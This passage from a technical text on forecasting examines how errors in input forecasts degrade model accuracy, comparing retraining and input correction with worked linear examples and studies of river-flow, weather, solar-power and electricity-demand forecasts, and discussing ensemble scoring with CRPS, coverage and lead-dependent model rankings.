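Several models from the 1970s had been right partly by luck. They left out the ocean's slow uptake of heat, so they projected too much warming for a given forcing, but they also included only carbon dioxide, so their forcing was too low. When the comparison removed this cancellation, Mitchell's projection was no longer consistent with observations.

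Dividing by forcing substitutes for rerunning the old models with observed emissions, but it assumes that warming is proportional to forcing. It works badly when forcing levels off while the ocean is still warming. Hansen's Scenario C, which assumed drastic cuts and nearly constant forcing after 2000, fell from 0.66 to 0.28. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) notes that such tests have come only decades after publication, when newer models had long replaced the ones tested, so it scores models on recent observed changes and on three periods from the past 127,000 years.

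A good score in run A supports a conditional claim only if the relation between input and target stays the same when the input changes. *Analysing differences between scenarios* (Hendry and Pretis, 2023) calls this invariance. Invariance can fail when someone changes the input on purpose. Suppose an electricity supplier has always raised prices together with its rivals, and customers have responded by using slightly less. A model fitted to those years could do very well in run A and still be badly wrong about what happens if the supplier raises its price alone, because customers would then leave. Hendry and Pretis give the example of lockdowns that people offset with illegal parties and travel. They recommend checking whether the fitted relation held through earlier abrupt changes in the input.

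They also show that, in a simple linear model, the difference between two scenario forecasts is the estimated slope times the assumed change in the input. The difference is therefore statistically significant whenever the slope is, and it adds no evidence beyond the slope estimate.

### Estimates from published forecasts

Outsiders often can't make the three runs, because institutions publish their forecasts and some of their assumptions but not their models. They can still check whether forecasts based on less accurate assumptions tend to be less accurate. Engelke, Heinisch and Schult (2019), in *How Forecast Accuracy Depends on Conditioning Assumptions*, collected forecasts of German economic growth for 1992–2018 from 12 institutions. For about 620 of these forecasts, they also had the assumptions about the oil price, the dollar exchange rate and world trade. They regressed the squared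 error of each growth forecast on the squared errors of its assumptions.

The assumption errors accounted for just over 75% of the variation in the squared growth errors. Engelke and colleagues also estimate that the RMSE would fall from 1.52 to 1.13 percentage points if every assumption had been correct, which reduces the mean squared error by about 45%, from 2.31 to 1.28. The 75% is higher partly because it measures how closely the squared errors in the assumptions and in growth rise and fall together, not how much of the growth error the assumptions caused. It also comes from a regression on the three assumptions alone. The estimate of 1.13 comes from one that also controls for the year, the institution and the horizon, in which the coefficient on world trade is less than half as large.

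Neither result is purely causal, because one shock can cause both errors. Suppose a banking crisis cuts German output by 5% and world trade by 15%, and none of the loss in output comes through trade. Forecasters would miss both falls, so their errors would be correlated. A correct trade assumption would have improved the growth forecast of a model that works only through trade, but only because the fall in trade was a sign of the crisis, so the improvement would not measure the effect of trade on growth.

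2009 was close to this case, with German output down 5.6% and world trade down 12.7%. When Engelke and colleagues left out the forecasts for that year, about 6% of the sample, the share of variation explained fell from 75% to 29%. It was 13% for the years before 2008. The coefficient on world trade remained positive in both samples, so the link between the errors doesn't depend on the crisis, though the 75% figure does.

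Engelke and colleagues acknowledge that their results are causal only if forecasters settle their assumptions before they forecast growth, and are otherwise correlations. Forecasters may well make both together, or change an assumption at the last minute without redoing the forecast.

Glas and Heinisch's *Conditional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2021) criticises the earlier study, which Heinisch co-wrote, for having only about twice as many observations as parameters in its full version. The 2021 paper uses the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, with about 6,000 forecasts each for inflation, growth and unemployment in 2002–2019. Errors in the assumptions about oil prices, exchange rates, interest rates and wages explained 30–50% of the variation in the forecast errors. This rose to 60–80% when the regression also allowed for differences between institutions, dates and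 horizons. The lower range better reflects the role of the assumptions, because the increase comes from other factors that made some years or forecasters worse than others.

Glas and Heinisch conclude that the forecasters could have nearly doubled their accuracy by anticipating outside conditions correctly. This is probably too optimistic, particularly for interest rates. The European Central Bank cuts rates when growth or inflation disappoints, so a wrong interest-rate assumption often results from the same surprise that made the growth forecast wrong. Glas and Heinisch are careful not to claim that errors in the assumptions cause the forecast errors.

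The institutions could replace these correlations with a direct measurement by rerunning their old forecasts with the correct assumptions, as Haitovsky and colleagues did for the American models of the 1960s.

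## Training the model on the inputs it will receive

Refitting the model on forecast temperatures can remove part of the difference in error between run B and run A. A slope fitted to measured temperatures is too steep for forecast temperatures, which are partly wrong, so the predicted demand varies too much.

The *mismatch loss* is the part of the real-time gap that disappears when the analyst trains the model on the kind of inputs it will receive. The *information loss* is the part that remains, because a forecast of the input contains less information about the target than the observed value does.

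### How large each loss is

Take the linear model y = βx + ε again, with β = 2, σε² = 1 and Var(x) = 1. Suppose now that each input forecast is the true value plus random noise of variance v:

x̂ = x + noise

A forecaster who keeps the old slope issues βx̂ and misses by ε − β × noise, so

MSE with the old slope = σε² + β²v

The noise raises the variance of the input from 1 to 1 + v but leaves its covariance with the target at β. The slope with the smallest squared error is the covariance divided by the variance:

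best slope = β / (1 + v)

MSE with the best slope = σε² + β²v / (1 + v)

If v = 0.5, the old slope of 2 gives an MSE of 3.0, while the best slope, 1.33, gives 2.33. The best slope is two-thirds of the old one because when the forecast is 1.5 degrees above average, the actual value is on average only 1 degree above. With observed inputs the MSE is 1, so using forecast inputs with the old slope raises it by 2.0, of which 1.33 is information loss and 0.67 is mismatch loss.

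| Noise variance v | Best slope | MSE, old slope | MSE, best slope | Information loss | Mismatch loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 1.40 | 1.36 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 3.00 | 2.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 9.00 | 3.67 | 2.67 | 5.33 |

The mismatch accounts for v / (1 + v) of the gap, so refitting removes little of it when the input forecasts are accurate and much of it when they are poor. Leaving the input out gives an MSE of 5, so by the break-even rule the old model should drop the input once v exceeds 1. The refitted model's MSE stays below 5 at any noise level because its slope shrinks towards zero as the forecasts get worse.

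How the gap divides between information loss and mismatch also depends on the kind of forecast. A best possible forecast varies less than the observations, and the right slope for it is still β. The whole gap is then information loss, as in the earlier example where the MSE rose from 1 to 2.6. The mean of a good ensemble comes close to this. A single weather model run varies as much as the real weather and needs a slope of βρ. With the earlier correlation of 0.77, using β for a single run raises the MSE by 1.8, of which only about 0.2 is mismatch. A constant bias b in the input adds β²b² to the MSE, all of it mismatch, because a new intercept removes it.

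To measure the two losses separately, the analyst adds a run D, which uses the same forecast inputs as run B but a model refitted to archived forecasts from earlier years. B − D estimates the mismatch loss, and D − A estimates the information loss. The refitted model is rarely the best possible one, because it may have been fitted to only a few years of data, so this method tends to understate the mismatch loss and overstate the information loss.

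Refitting makes the model less accurate when its inputs are exact. With a slope of 1.33 and observed values of x, the MSE is 1.44 instead of 1. An analyst who compares the two models in an observed-input test will therefore keep the wrong one for daily forecasting. But the old slope is still right for conditional forecasts, such as the grid planner's for a 38°C day, so an organisation that makes both kinds of forecast needs both models.

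### Perfect prog and model output statistics

Weather forecasters have argued about this choice since the 1960s. Early computer models predicted pressure and wind high in the atmosphere but not the temperature or rain in a given town, so forecasters used statistical equations to estimate the local weather from those predictions. They could fit the equations to observed upper-air conditions or to the conditions the computer model had forecast.

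Meteorologists call the method that uses observations *perfect prog*, short for "perfect prognosis", because it treats the computer's forecast as perfect. The usual reference is a 1959 paper by William Klein of the US Weather Bureau and colleagues. The method that uses forecasts is *model output statistics*, or MOS. NOAA's *What is MOS?* quotes the 1972 definition by Bob Glahn and Dale Lowry, which specifies model forecasts at "some projection time(s)", meaning particular lead times.

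*Operational NWP Postprocessing* (Glahn, 2020), a first-hand history, traces perfect prog to a study Klein published in 1948. Klein related five-day rainfall in the Tennessee Valley to maps of the air flow about three kilometres up over the same five days. On new data, with observed maps, the method picked the right rainfall class about two-thirds of the time and did better than the official forecaster. With maps forecasters had drawn in advance, it was right about a quarter of the time and did worse than the forecaster. Klein concluded that the forecast maps had to improve before the method could be useful.

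Glahn thought the equations should be fitted to the forecasts at each lead time. In the mid-1960s this was impossible, because the Weather Bureau kept changing its computer models and nobody had saved a long run of forecasts from any of them. Glahn and Lowry therefore built their own small model for the eastern United States, ran it every day and kept the output. When they issued their first wind forecasts in June 1968, they had only a few months of data, so they pooled all the stations to estimate a single set of coefficients. Two years later they had enough data to fit each station separately.

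Two changes at the Weather Bureau then showed the strengths and weaknesses of each method. In October 1969 a new treatment of moisture made the main model's forecasts too dry over the eastern states. Glahn and Lowry's rain equations, fitted to the older version, became too dry as well, and within weeks they had to replace them with equations that didn't use the main model. They later excluded the 1970 data when refitting. Klein's temperature equations had used output from older, simpler models. When his group switched them to the main model in March 1970, without changing the equations, the forecasts became about as accurate as those made by human forecasters, and they replaced the human forecasts that April.

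In the linear example, suppose an upgrade of the weather model cuts the noise variance from 0.5 to 0.1. The perfect-prog slope of 2 now gives an MSE of 1.40, while the MOS slope of 1.33, fitted to the old forecasts, gives 1.62. The MOS model, which was more accurate before the upgrade, is now less accurate until the analyst refits it.

Even so, MOS became the preferred method for everyday forecasting. *The Early Years*, a conference talk on Glahn's career, reports that extensive testing found it superior. Glahn (2013), in *Statistics in Hydrometeorological Forecasting*, says that some countries still use perfect prog where they lack enough archived forecasts. Reforecasts ease that shortage. Hamill, Whitaker and Wei (2004), in *Ensemble reforecasting*, ran a 1998 version of the American global model over past dates. Equations fitted to these reforecasts improved probability forecasts of temperature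 and rain for six to ten days ahead and for the second week.

### A long record or a matching one

Observed inputs often go back decades, while archived forecasts may cover a few years. Fitting to the short record removes the mismatch but adds estimation error. For a linear model with k coefficients and n independent past forecasts, the estimation error multiplies the MSE by about

1 + k / (n − k − 1)

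Suppose the model has ten coefficients and the long record is good enough to estimate the old ones exactly. With v = 0.5, refitting lowers the MSE from 3.0 to 2.33 before estimation error, so it is worthwhile once the archive has more than about 46 independent forecasts. With v = 0.1, it lowers the MSE only from 1.40 to 1.36, and the archive needs more than about 386. Weather on consecutive days is not independent, so the archive must cover more days than that. Because refitting requires fewer forecasts when v is large, a short archive is more likely to justify it at long lead times, where the input forecasts are poor, than at one day.

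Since v grows with the lead time, each lead needs its own slope. Suppose v is 0.1 at one day, 0.5 at four days and 2 at ten. A single slope fitted to all three leads would be 1.07, and its MSE would be 1.98 at one day, 2.44 at four and 4.16 at ten. Separate slopes would reduce these to 1.36, 2.33 and 3.67. The shared slope raises the MSE most at one day, where it gives too little weight to a good forecast. The old slope of 2 would be better there.

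Glahn describes the same fault in perfect-prog rain probabilities. At very long leads, the probabilities should have been close to the usual frequency of rain, but they varied about as much as at short leads because a slope fitted to observations doesn't shrink as the forecasts become less accurate. A neural network can avoid the problem without a separate model for each lead if it receives the lead time as an input and is trained on forecasts at every lead.

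An analyst with no archive can train on simulated forecasts, made with the noise recipe described earlier. The noise doesn't have to be exactly right. If the true v is 0.5 and the analyst assumes 1, the fitted slope is 1.0 and the real-time MSE is 2.5, compared with 3.0 for a model fitted to exact inputs.

### BiasCast: retraining river models in Central Europe

In *BiasCast*, Konold, Feigl and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of training an LSTM to forecast the next day's maximum flow in 451 Central European catchments with little human influence. They trained on 2003–2009 and tested on 2014–2017. The weather forecasts were ECMWF's one-day-ahead HRES values for temperature, dew point, rain, sunshine and evaporation. For past days, they used up to 31 variables from reanalysis, weather stations and satellites, which the table groups as "reanalysis".

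| Training | Weather for the past year | Weather for the forecast day | Median NSE | Mean NSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reanalysis, 5 variables | Reanalysis | Reanalysis | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| The same model, not retrained | Forecasts | Forecasts | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Forecasts only | Forecasts | Forecasts | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Reanalysis, then all weights retrained on forecasts | Forecasts | Forecasts | 0.41 | 0.35 |
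| Reanalysis, then input layers retrained on forecasts | Forecasts | Forecasts | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Encoder–decoder | Reanalysis, 31 variables | Forecasts | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Sequential | Reanalysis, 31 variables | Forecasts | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Sequential with recent flow | Reanalysis, 31 variables, and flow | Forecasts | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Reanalysis, 31 variables | Reanalysis | Reanalysis | 0.69 | 0.39 |

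The first two rows are runs A and B, and the next three are versions of run D. The gap between A and B is 0.25, and the best retrained version closes 0.11 of it. Mismatch therefore accounts for at least about two-fifths of the gap, if the difference between medians is a fair guide.

Information loss probably doesn't account for all of the remaining 0.14. HRES changed between the training and test years, and moved to a finer grid in March 2016, so even the models trained on forecasts were tested on a somewhat different product. The table also doesn't establish which way of retraining is best. The three retrained versions differ by only a few hundredths, Konold and colleagues tuned the models with one random seed, and simplifying the retrained input layers lowered that version's score from 0.44 to 0.39.

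Both pre-trained versions have a higher mean than the model trained on forecasts alone, which shows that pre-training helped the worst catchments. Retraining only the input layers, which convert the weather into the numbers that the LSTM processes, kept the LSTM weights learned from the reanalysis and left far fewer to learn from the seven years of forecasts.

The fall from 0.58 to 0.33 overstates how much accuracy a real forecaster would lose, because in that test one-day forecasts replaced the weather data for the whole past year, not just the next day. The encoder–decoder and sequential designs are closer to real use because they take reanalysis for the past and a forecast only for the final day. The encoder–decoder uses one LSTM for the past and another for the forecast day, with a small network that passes the first one's internal state to the second. The sequential design uses the same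 LSTM for both and changes only its input layers.

These designs also receive 31 variables for the past instead of five, so their higher scores don't come only from better handling of forecast errors. The sequential model's 0.63 is most fairly compared with the 0.69 of the model given observed values of all 31 variables on every day. The real-time gap one day ahead is then about 0.06, though the two models are not built identically. For the latest days in a live system, Konold and colleagues suggest replacing reanalysis with national products such as Austria's INCA, which combines station and other data almost immediately.

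Adding the river's recent flow raised the median to 0.71, above the 0.69 of the model with observed weather. The 0.69 model had no flow data, so its lower score doesn't show that forecast weather works better than observed weather. Recent flow indicates how wet the catchment is, which would help with either kind of weather. In Austria the gauge readings arrive about two hours late, so a real forecaster could use them. The comparison doesn't include persistence, which would be a demanding benchmark at one day.

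The encoder–decoder's mean NSE is only 0.02 almost entirely because of one catchment, where the NSE was −158. Without it, the mean would be 0.37. But the encoder–decoder also did worse than the forecast-only model in 90 catchments, compared with 16 for the sequential design.

Konold and colleagues also tried giving the models past forecasts alongside past reanalysis, so that the models could learn how the forecasts usually err. This did not consistently help. The sequential model's median went from 0.63 to 0.62, and its mean fell from 0.57 to 0.19 because its predictions for a few catchments became much worse.

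The largest improvements were in dry catchments, although the reanalysis and forecast data differed most in high, snowy ones. Konold and colleagues explain that snowmelt follows the seasons and the LSTM carries it over from earlier months, so errors in one day's weather matter less in snowy catchments. In the linear formula, the mismatch loss is β²v²/(1 + v), so the loss is small for a catchment with a small β, even when its input forecasts are poor.

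Their measure of the difference, the *Wasserstein distance*, also ignores timing. It compares how often each amount of rain occurs in the two data sets, not whether the rain falls on the same days. A forecast could have a distance of zero with every storm on the wrong day, yet a model fitted to observed rain would still respond too strongly to it. An analyst deciding whether to retrain should also check the correlation between forecast and observed inputs.

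### AIFL: reanalysis first, then forecasts

Taccari and colleagues compared three ways of training AIFL, ECMWF's global river model, on one-day-ahead weather forecasts. Their own method first trains the model on 40 years of reanalysis from 18,588 catchments, then trains all its weights further on 2016–2019 forecasts for the 2,010 catchments with flow records in those years. The second stage changes the weights in smaller steps so that the model keeps more of what it learned in the first.

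| Training | Median KGE′ |
|---|---|
| Reanalysis, then forecasts | 0.663 |
| Forecasts only | 0.645 |
| Reanalysis and forecasts mixed at random in one stage | 0.604 |

The two-stage model beat the forecast-only model in 56% of catchments and the mixed model in 64%. Its lead of 0.018 over the forecast-only model is modest. When Taccari and colleagues repeated both training stages with other random seeds, the median ranged from 0.660 to 0.674, so the lead is slightly larger than the variation between runs. They attribute the lead to the thousands of extra catchments in the first stage, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of record length.

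The poor result for mixing isn't conclusive, since RiverFormer did better with a mixture than with forecast years alone. Mixing may have done poorly because a single set of weights had to suit both kinds of weather data. Marzban, Sandgathe and Kalnay (2006), in *Utilizing Reanalysis Data in MOS or Perfect Prog*, had already proposed using reanalysis to combine the two approaches for weather forecasts.

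Taccari and colleagues also scored the model before and after the second stage, using forecast inputs both times. The median change in KGE′ was −0.013, a slight loss, and only 45% of catchments improved, but the mean KGE′ rose from 0.21 to 0.44.

Both are possible because KGE′ can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit, so a catchment that scores −3 can improve far more than one that already scores 0.7. In 18% of catchments the score rose by more than 0.1, and the average rise among them was 1.75. These rises add 0.18 × 1.75 ≈ 0.31 to the mean over all catchments. The other catchments together lowered it by about 0.08, which leaves the observed increase of 0.23. The median depends only on the catchments in the middle, where the typical change was slightly negative.

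The rain peaks in the forecasts for the Hokitika River in New Zealand are too high, and the model trained only on reanalysis predicted too much flow there, even between storms. After the second stage of training, which used forecasts, its predictions matched the gauge much better. The error from this bias is the term β²b², which refitting removes completely in a linear model.

Elsewhere the second stage made forecasts worse, and 23% of catchments lost more than 0.1. An agency with one catchment should compare both versions on a validation year and keep the better one. An agency running a global service may still prefer the second stage everywhere, because a badly wrong forecast does more damage than a slightly less accurate one.

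In AIFL's typical catchment, switching to forecast inputs seems to have caused little loss of accuracy that retraining could recover, unlike in BiasCast. One likely reason is that AIFL's reanalysis and forecasts both come from ECMWF and use the same five variables. Konold and colleagues took their five reanalysis variables from four different products, so the switch also changed the source of their model's rain and evaporation data. Choosing training data from the same family as the forecasts is an easy way to reduce mismatch.

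AIFL's second stage used only one-day-ahead forecasts, so by the argument for separate fits, its weights should be least suitable at the longest lead times. This may explain part of the drop in its scores as the lead time approaches ten days.

### Correcting the inputs instead

An analyst can also leave the model alone and correct the input forecasts before it receives them. In the linear example, the correction divides each forecast by 1 + v, which gives the average true value for that forecast. The old slope then gives

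β × x̂ / (1 + v)

This is exactly the refitted model, with the same MSE of 2.33. For a linear model with one input, the two methods are equivalent.

*Quantile mapping*, a common correction, instead replaces each forecast with the observed value of the same rank, so that the largest forecast becomes the largest observation. In the example, it would reduce the variance of the forecasts from 1.5 to 1 and the MSE to 2.47, recovering about four-fifths of the mismatch loss. But if the forecasts already vary as much as the weather, as those from a single run of a weather model do, quantile mapping leaves them almost unchanged apart from correcting any bias. They still need shrinking towards the average, so the model will keep responding to them too strongly.

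Shrinking the inputs can bias the predictions when the response is not linear. Suppose a stream rises only when more than 20 millimetres of rain falls, by one unit for each extra millimetre, and a forecast leaves an even chance of 0 or 60 millimetres. Given the average rainfall of 30 millimetres, the model predicts a rise of 10, but the average of the two possible rises, 0 and 40, is 20. Correcting the rain to its average would therefore make the model underestimate floods. Running the model on a corrected ensemble or training it to predict flow directly from the rainfall forecasts avoids this bias.

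Konold and colleagues argue for training on the flow for another reason. Rain gauges miss some of the rain in strong wind and cover only a few points, so correcting towards gauge data passes on the gauges' errors. A river gauge measures the response of the whole catchment. This is a good argument in mountains with few rain gauges, but flow records can also be wrong. In one of their catchments the models kept predicting far more water than the gauge recorded, possibly because people were taking water out upstream.

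Correcting the input forecasts is often the only practical choice for a physical river model, which has few adjustable parameters and takes a long time to calibrate. Liu and colleagues used a neural network to correct the rain forecasts for such a model on the upper Yangtze. This cut the RMSE of the rain forecasts by about 35% over the 60 days and raised their correlation with observed rain from 0.62 to 0.74.

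Rescaling could not have raised the correlation in that way. The network also used forecasts of wind, humidity, temperature and cloud, including those for the surrounding area, which gave it information that the rain forecast lacked. The information loss depends on everything the forecaster knows at issue time, so a correction that uses more of that knowledge can recover some of the loss that would remain after refitting on the rain forecast alone.

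Correcting the input forecasts is usually enough when their main fault is a steady bias, as with the seasonal forecasts for the Mica dam. A short archive is sufficient because a shift has only one coefficient for each lead and season. Several models can use the same corrected forecasts, and when the weather service upgrades its system, the analyst has to refit only the correction. Retraining the model is more worthwhile when the target responds sharply to its inputs, when several inputs err together, or when the model's own errors tend to coincide with those of the inputs, because only a fit to the target itself accounts for the combined effect.

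## Scoring and ranking models under uncertain inputs

Forecasters often use a model's past errors to set the width of its forecast intervals. If those errors come from a test with observed inputs, the intervals will be too narrow in real time. In the linear example with a slope of 2, the observed-input error has a standard deviation of 1, so with Gaussian errors a 90% interval extends 1.645 either side of the forecast. With forecast inputs the error variance is 2.6, a standard deviation of 1.61, so the same interval contains only about 69% of outcomes. At leads where the input forecast is no better than the long-run average, the error variance is 5 and coverage falls to 54%.

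The easiest remedy is to base the interval's width on real-time errors at the same lead time. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (Becker, Krüger and Schienle, 2024) does this for the International Monetary Fund's forecasts of growth and inflation. At each lead time, the half-width of the interval is a percentile of the sizes of the Fund's past errors. With 19 past errors, for example, the 18th smallest gives a 90% interval, because the next error is equally likely to take any of 20 places in the ranking and 18 of them are inside the interval.

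The Fund's past errors already include whatever it got wrong about oil prices or interest rates, so the intervals need no separate allowance for the inputs. The intervals' coverage was close to the stated level, and they scored as well as or better than more complex time-series models. Becker and colleagues ignore the sign of the errors, because in a short record most errors may have the same sign, and the interval could then leave out the forecast. When the interval for a longer horizon is narrower than the one for the neighbouring shorter horizon, they average the two widths.

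This method gives every forecast at the same lead time the same width, whether the weather is settled or a storm is coming. With an ensemble of input forecasts, the width can differ between the two situations.

### Running every member through the model

The model needs a separate run for each ensemble member. The stream described earlier, for example, rises only when more than 20 millimetres of rain falls. If three members forecast 0, 10 and 50 millimetres, a model given their average of 20 predicts no runoff. Separate runs predict runoffs of 0, 0 and 30 millimetres, with an average of 10 and a one-in-three chance of a flood.

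Where the response levels off, however, forecasting from the average input gives too high a result. If three sunshine forecasts for a solar plant correspond to 40, 80 and 120% of its capacity, the plant would produce 40, 80 and 100%, or 73% on average. Forecasting from the average sunshine would give 80%.

To get a full forecast distribution, the analyst can follow these steps for each issue time:

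1. Run the fitted model once with each ensemble member. Keep each member's whole sequence of days together, because the flow on day five also depends on that member's rain on days one to four.
2. Add the model's own error. Draw past errors from an observed-input test on dates outside the fitting period, and add them to each run. Twenty draws for each of 51 members give 1,020 possible outcomes. River models usually make larger errors at high flows, so the draws should come from days with similar flow.
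3. Take the intervals and flood probabilities from the pooled outcomes.

Forecast intervals need to account for both input error and model error. In the linear example, input error contributes a variance of 1.6 and model error contributes 1. If model error is left out, even a large input ensemble with exactly the right spread gives 90% intervals that contain only about 80% of outcomes.

The HydroDiffusion test, by contrast, leaves out weather uncertainty, because all 50 flow sequences in each forecast used the same weather run. The forecast probabilities of high flow were too high, and above a probability of about 0.6 the forecasts were less accurate than always forecasting the usual frequency. Wang and colleagues attribute this to underpredicted extremes and too little spread in the ensemble. Using a single weather run probably accounts for part of the missing spread.

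### Coverage, spread and the CRPS

Coverage, the share of observations inside an interval, can also test a raw ensemble. The range from the lowest to the highest of K members should contain a share of

(K − 1) / (K + 1)

of the observations, because the observation is equally likely to take any of K + 1 places among the members and two of those places are outside the range. With five members the share is 67%, and with 51 it is 96.15%.

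An interval can have the right coverage even when it is biased or uninformative. If both ends are too high, more observations fall below the interval and fewer fall above it, so the total number of misses may still be right. The analyst should therefore count misses above and below separately. An interval based only on the season's usual range can also have perfect coverage, but it gives no information specific to the coming week.

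The *spread-to-error ratio* compares how far the members scatter with how far their average misses:

ratio = √(mean ensemble variance) / RMSE of the ensemble mean

Suppose the ensemble variance is 4 on one day and 12 on the next, and the ensemble mean misses by 3 and 5. The ratio of spread to error is √8 / √17 = 0.69, so the ensemble is too narrow. A reliable ensemble of n members has a ratio of √(n/(n + 1)), which is 0.91 for five members and 0.99 for 51. It is slightly below 1 because the mean of n members has some sampling error.

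The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, measures accuracy and spread together. For members f₁ to f_K and an observation y,

CRPS = (1/K) Σ |f_k − y| − (1/2K²) ΣΣ |f_k − f_l|

The first term is the average absolute error of the ensemble members. The second is half the average absolute difference between pairs of members, and subtracting it keeps the score from penalising an ensemble just for being spread out. Lower scores are better. The CRPS has the same unit as the target and equals the absolute error for a single forecast, so an analyst can compare an ensemble directly with a single forecast.

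The table gives scores for three runoff forecasts, assuming the ensemble is right, that is, runoff has a two-thirds chance of being 0 and a one-third chance of being 30.

| Forecast | CRPS if runoff is 0 | CRPS if runoff is 30 | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 0, 0 and 30 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| Single forecast of 0 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Single forecast of 10 | 10 | 20 | 13.3 |

The ensemble scores best on average, although the forecast of zero beats it on most days. Forecasting the average runoff of 10 gives a larger absolute error than forecasting zero but a smaller mean squared error (200 against 300). An analyst who reduces an ensemble to one number should therefore score its median with the absolute error and its mean with the squared error.

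### Counting the input error twice

The second step above assumes the past errors come from a test with observed inputs. If the analyst has refitted the model to forecast inputs, its errors on those inputs already include the input error. In the linear example, these errors have a variance of 2.6, and adding them to an ensemble whose spread contributes another 1.6 raises the variance to 4.2. The 90% interval is then 27% too wide and contains about 96% of outcomes.

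The analyst can avoid this in two simple ways. One is to combine the ensemble with errors from a model fitted to and tested on observed inputs. The other is to make one forecast from the ensemble mean and add that forecast's real-time errors, but this loses the daily changes in spread.

A third option is to run the ensemble through the model and then fit a statistical correction to its output. Sharma, Ghimire and Siddique (2021), in *Machine Learning for Postprocessing Ensemble Streamflow Forecasts*, did this for a river in the eastern United States that drains 381 square kilometres. They ran an 11-member weather ensemble through a physical river model, then trained a separate LSTM for each lead time and member to predict the error, which came from both the weather forecasts and the river model. Widening the corrected ensemble by the full size of its remaining errors would count the weather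 uncertainty twice, because the differences between members already represent it.

These corrections can also make an ensemble too narrow. Sharma and colleagues trained the networks on squared error, which moves each member towards the average outcome and so reduces the spread between them. The analyst should recompute the spread-to-error ratio after any correction.

### Solar power in Hungary and demand in France

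Mayer, Baran and colleagues (2025), in *Post-processing of ensemble photovoltaic power forecasts with distributional and quantile regression methods*, used ECMWF's 51-member weather ensemble to forecast solar power at seven Hungarian plants. They ran each member through a physical model of the plant, which accounts for the angle of the sun, shading, panel temperature and the inverter's limit. The weather forecasts came from the midnight run, which arrives before the electricity market's noon deadline, and covered 24 to 48 hours ahead.

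They then compared seven statistical corrections, fitted to forecast-driven output from 2019–2022 and tested on 2023. The table shows three of them, with all figures as percentages of average daytime output.

| Version | CRPS | MAE of the median | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 21.33 | 27.58 | 9.79 |
| Bell-shaped distribution fitted to the ensemble | 18.95 | 26.46 | 5.19 |
| Linear quantile regression | 18.65 | 26.39 | 2.12 |
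| Neural network that predicts quantiles | 18.18 | 25.84 | 1.68 |

The raw ensemble's range should have contained 96.15% of the observations, but even at the best time of day it contained only about 67%. After correction, coverage was very close to the 96.15% target around midday, and the best methods kept it there at nearly all hours. The CRPS fell by 15% while the error of the median fell by only 6%, so most of the benefit came from a better description of the uncertainty.

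The corrected intervals are wider than the raw ones, but Mayer and colleagues show that the raw ensemble needs wider intervals than the corrected forecasts do to contain the same share of observations.

Part of the shortfall comes from the weather forecasts. *Operational convection-permitting COSMO/ICON ensemble predictions at observation sites* found that raw weather ensembles gave the narrowest intervals of all the methods it tested in 2025 but lacked calibration. Statistical correction brought coverage much closer to the stated 90.48%. The Hungarian power forecasts also had a large bias and did not account for errors in the plant model.

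The Hungarian test is slightly easier than real use. Mayer and colleagues removed daytime records with zero output, which they attributed to faults or maintenance, but a forecaster can't know about a fault the day before. On the other hand, ECMWF doubled the ensemble's resolution in June 2023, halfway through the test year, so the corrections partly relied on forecasts from an older system.

A forecaster without an ensemble can use the disagreement between weather services. In *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models*, de Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey (2026) ran a model of French national electricity demand on three weather forecasts, one from Météo-France and two from ECMWF. For 24 hours ahead, the three demand forecasts had RMSEs of 1,004, 1,000 and 1,072 megawatts in 2024, and their plain average had an RMSE of 957 megawatts.

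They also used the standard deviation of the three demand forecasts to help set the width of the forecast distribution. They judged the extremes by the *quantile loss*. At the 99% level, the forecast is the demand that should be exceeded only 1% of the time. Each megawatt of actual demand above the forecast adds 0.99 to the loss, and each megawatt below it adds 0.01. The table shows the reduction in this loss relative to a simpler model that used only Météo-France's weather.

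| Method | Loss at the 1% level | Loss at the 99% level |
|---|---|---|
| Average of three forecasts, simple error distribution | −13% | −9% |
| Error size also varies with season, weather and demand | −18% | −11% |
| Error size also varies with the disagreement | −21% | −17% |

The last row was the best of several variants in the test years, so its advantage may be slightly overstated. These gains hardly appear in the CRPS, which gives the extremes little weight. With Météo-France's weather alone, letting the size of the error vary cut the CRPS only from 285 to 281 megawatts, but it lowered the loss by 14% at the 1% level and 11% at the 99% level. A grid operator that holds reserves for rare peaks should therefore compare models on the extreme quantiles as well.

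### When the ranking reverses

Suppose model A uses an uncertain input and model B ignores it, relying on the calendar. Model A is the linear model with a slope of 2, and its real-time MSE is

1 + 4σu²

Model B has an MSE of 2.2 whatever the input forecast. With observed inputs, σu² is zero and A's MSE is less than half of B's. The two MSEs are equal when 4σu² = 1.2, so B is more accurate once σu² exceeds 0.3.

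Since σu² grows with the lead time, the ranking can depend on the lead time. The table uses the earlier formula for an input that follows a first-order autoregression with variance 1 and φ = 0.95.

| Lead (steps) | σu² | MSE of A, observed input | MSE of A, forecast input | MSE of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 1.39 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 1 | 1.74 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 1 | 2.06 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 1 | 2.35 | 2.2 |
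| 5 | 0.40 | 1 | 2.61 | 2.2 |

An observed-input test would favour A at every lead. A real-time test that pooled all five leads would also favour A, with an average MSE of 2.03, even though B is better at the last two. Scoring each lead separately shows this difference, so an organisation can use A for the first three leads and B for the last two.

The same thing can happen between two models that both use the input, if the more accurate one also responds more strongly to it. That may be why Chronos-2 fell behind TimesNet as Kaljevic and colleagues increased the noise. Refitting can move the crossing point. If the input forecast is the true value plus noise, refitting A to forecast inputs raises the critical σu² from 0.3 to 0.43, so the analyst should refit all the models before ranking them.

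A ranking also needs simple benchmarks at each lead. The *persistence score* is the NSE with persistence in place of the mean as the reference:

persistence score = 1 − Σ (y − ŷ)² / Σ (y − y₀)²

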